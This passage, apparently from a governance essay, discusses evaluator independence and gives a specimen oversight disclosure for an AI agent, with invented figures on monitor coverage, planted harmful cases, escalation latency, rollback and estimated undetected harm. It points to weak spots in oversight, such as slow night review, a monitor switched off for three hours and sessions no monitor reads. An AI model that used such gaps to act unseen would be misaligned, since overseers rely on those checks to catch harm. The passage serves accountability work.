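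Independence also depends on money and editorial control. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, says evaluators should not belong to AI companies, do other significant business with them or accept payment that depends on their findings. It also asks companies to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff Transluce sends.

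Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A company would have to say which recommendations it accepted, and evaluators would take serious unresolved problems to its board. I would reject one option they mention, letting a company withdraw before evaluators publish.

 

If companies could do this quietly, the public would see mostly favourable reports. Voluntary assessments also expose participating companies to legal and reputational risk while protecting those that refuse.

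### A specimen disclosure

A company could fit the main figures on one page. The sample page below shows invented results from the running example, covering 90 days and eight reviewers. Each incident appears beside the step that failed. The near-miss column covers only cases where a step failed or nearly failed but staff still prevented the damage.

**AI agent oversight report, 90 days**

| Capacity | Test result (95% range) | Minimum | Incidents | Near misses |
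|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage: actions seen | 190 of 200 marked sessions, 95% (91–97%) | 95% | 9 | 3 |
| Coverage: harmful cases flagged | 160 of 200 planted cases, 80% (74–85%) | 80% | 14 | 5 |
| Reviewer bandwidth: flagged cases confirmed | 144 of 160, 90% (84–94%) | 85% | 6 | 2 |
| Escalation latency: confirmed cases decided in time | 101 of 144, 70% (62–77%) | 80%, **not met** | 185 | 31 |
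| Rollback: changes undone in rehearsal | 90 of 100, 90% (83–94%) | 90% | 43 | 12 |

- **Containment probability:** 43% (37–50%).
- **Activity:** 9 million actions, 17,100 alerts and a review load of 0.79.
- **All recorded harm:** 257 incidents and 398 near misses. Of the near misses, 388 passed through all five steps and ten came to light in other ways. The table leaves out 345 near misses in which no step came close to failing.
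- **Most serious harm tested:** leaks of customer records. Staff contained 3 of 12 planted leaks. One real leak occurred.
- **Use of oversight:** reviewers opened 99.6% of alerts. The monitor was off for three hours during one evaluation, with a manager's approval.
- **Changes:** no new model since the tests. The last full restoration rehearsal was 24 days before the end of the period.
- **Outside check:** an independent evaluator wrote half of the planted cases and observed the rehearsal. The company redacted no results.

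The test results and the counts are more useful together. The normal process contained 388 harmful actions, and the tests suggest it contains 43% of all harmful actions. Dividing 388 by 0.43 gives an estimate of about 900 harmful actions in the period, or 770 to 1,050 using the range for containment. The company recorded 655 incidents and near misses, so about 245 harmful actions probably went unnoticed. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the planted cases represent real harmful actions.

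The report also shows that night reviewers are an obvious priority for spending, because late decisions account for 185 of the 257 incidents and latency is the only measure below its minimum. The low count beside coverage, nine incidents, is weak evidence that coverage is adequate. When an agent does harm in a session that no monitor reads, the company learns of it only if someone complains.
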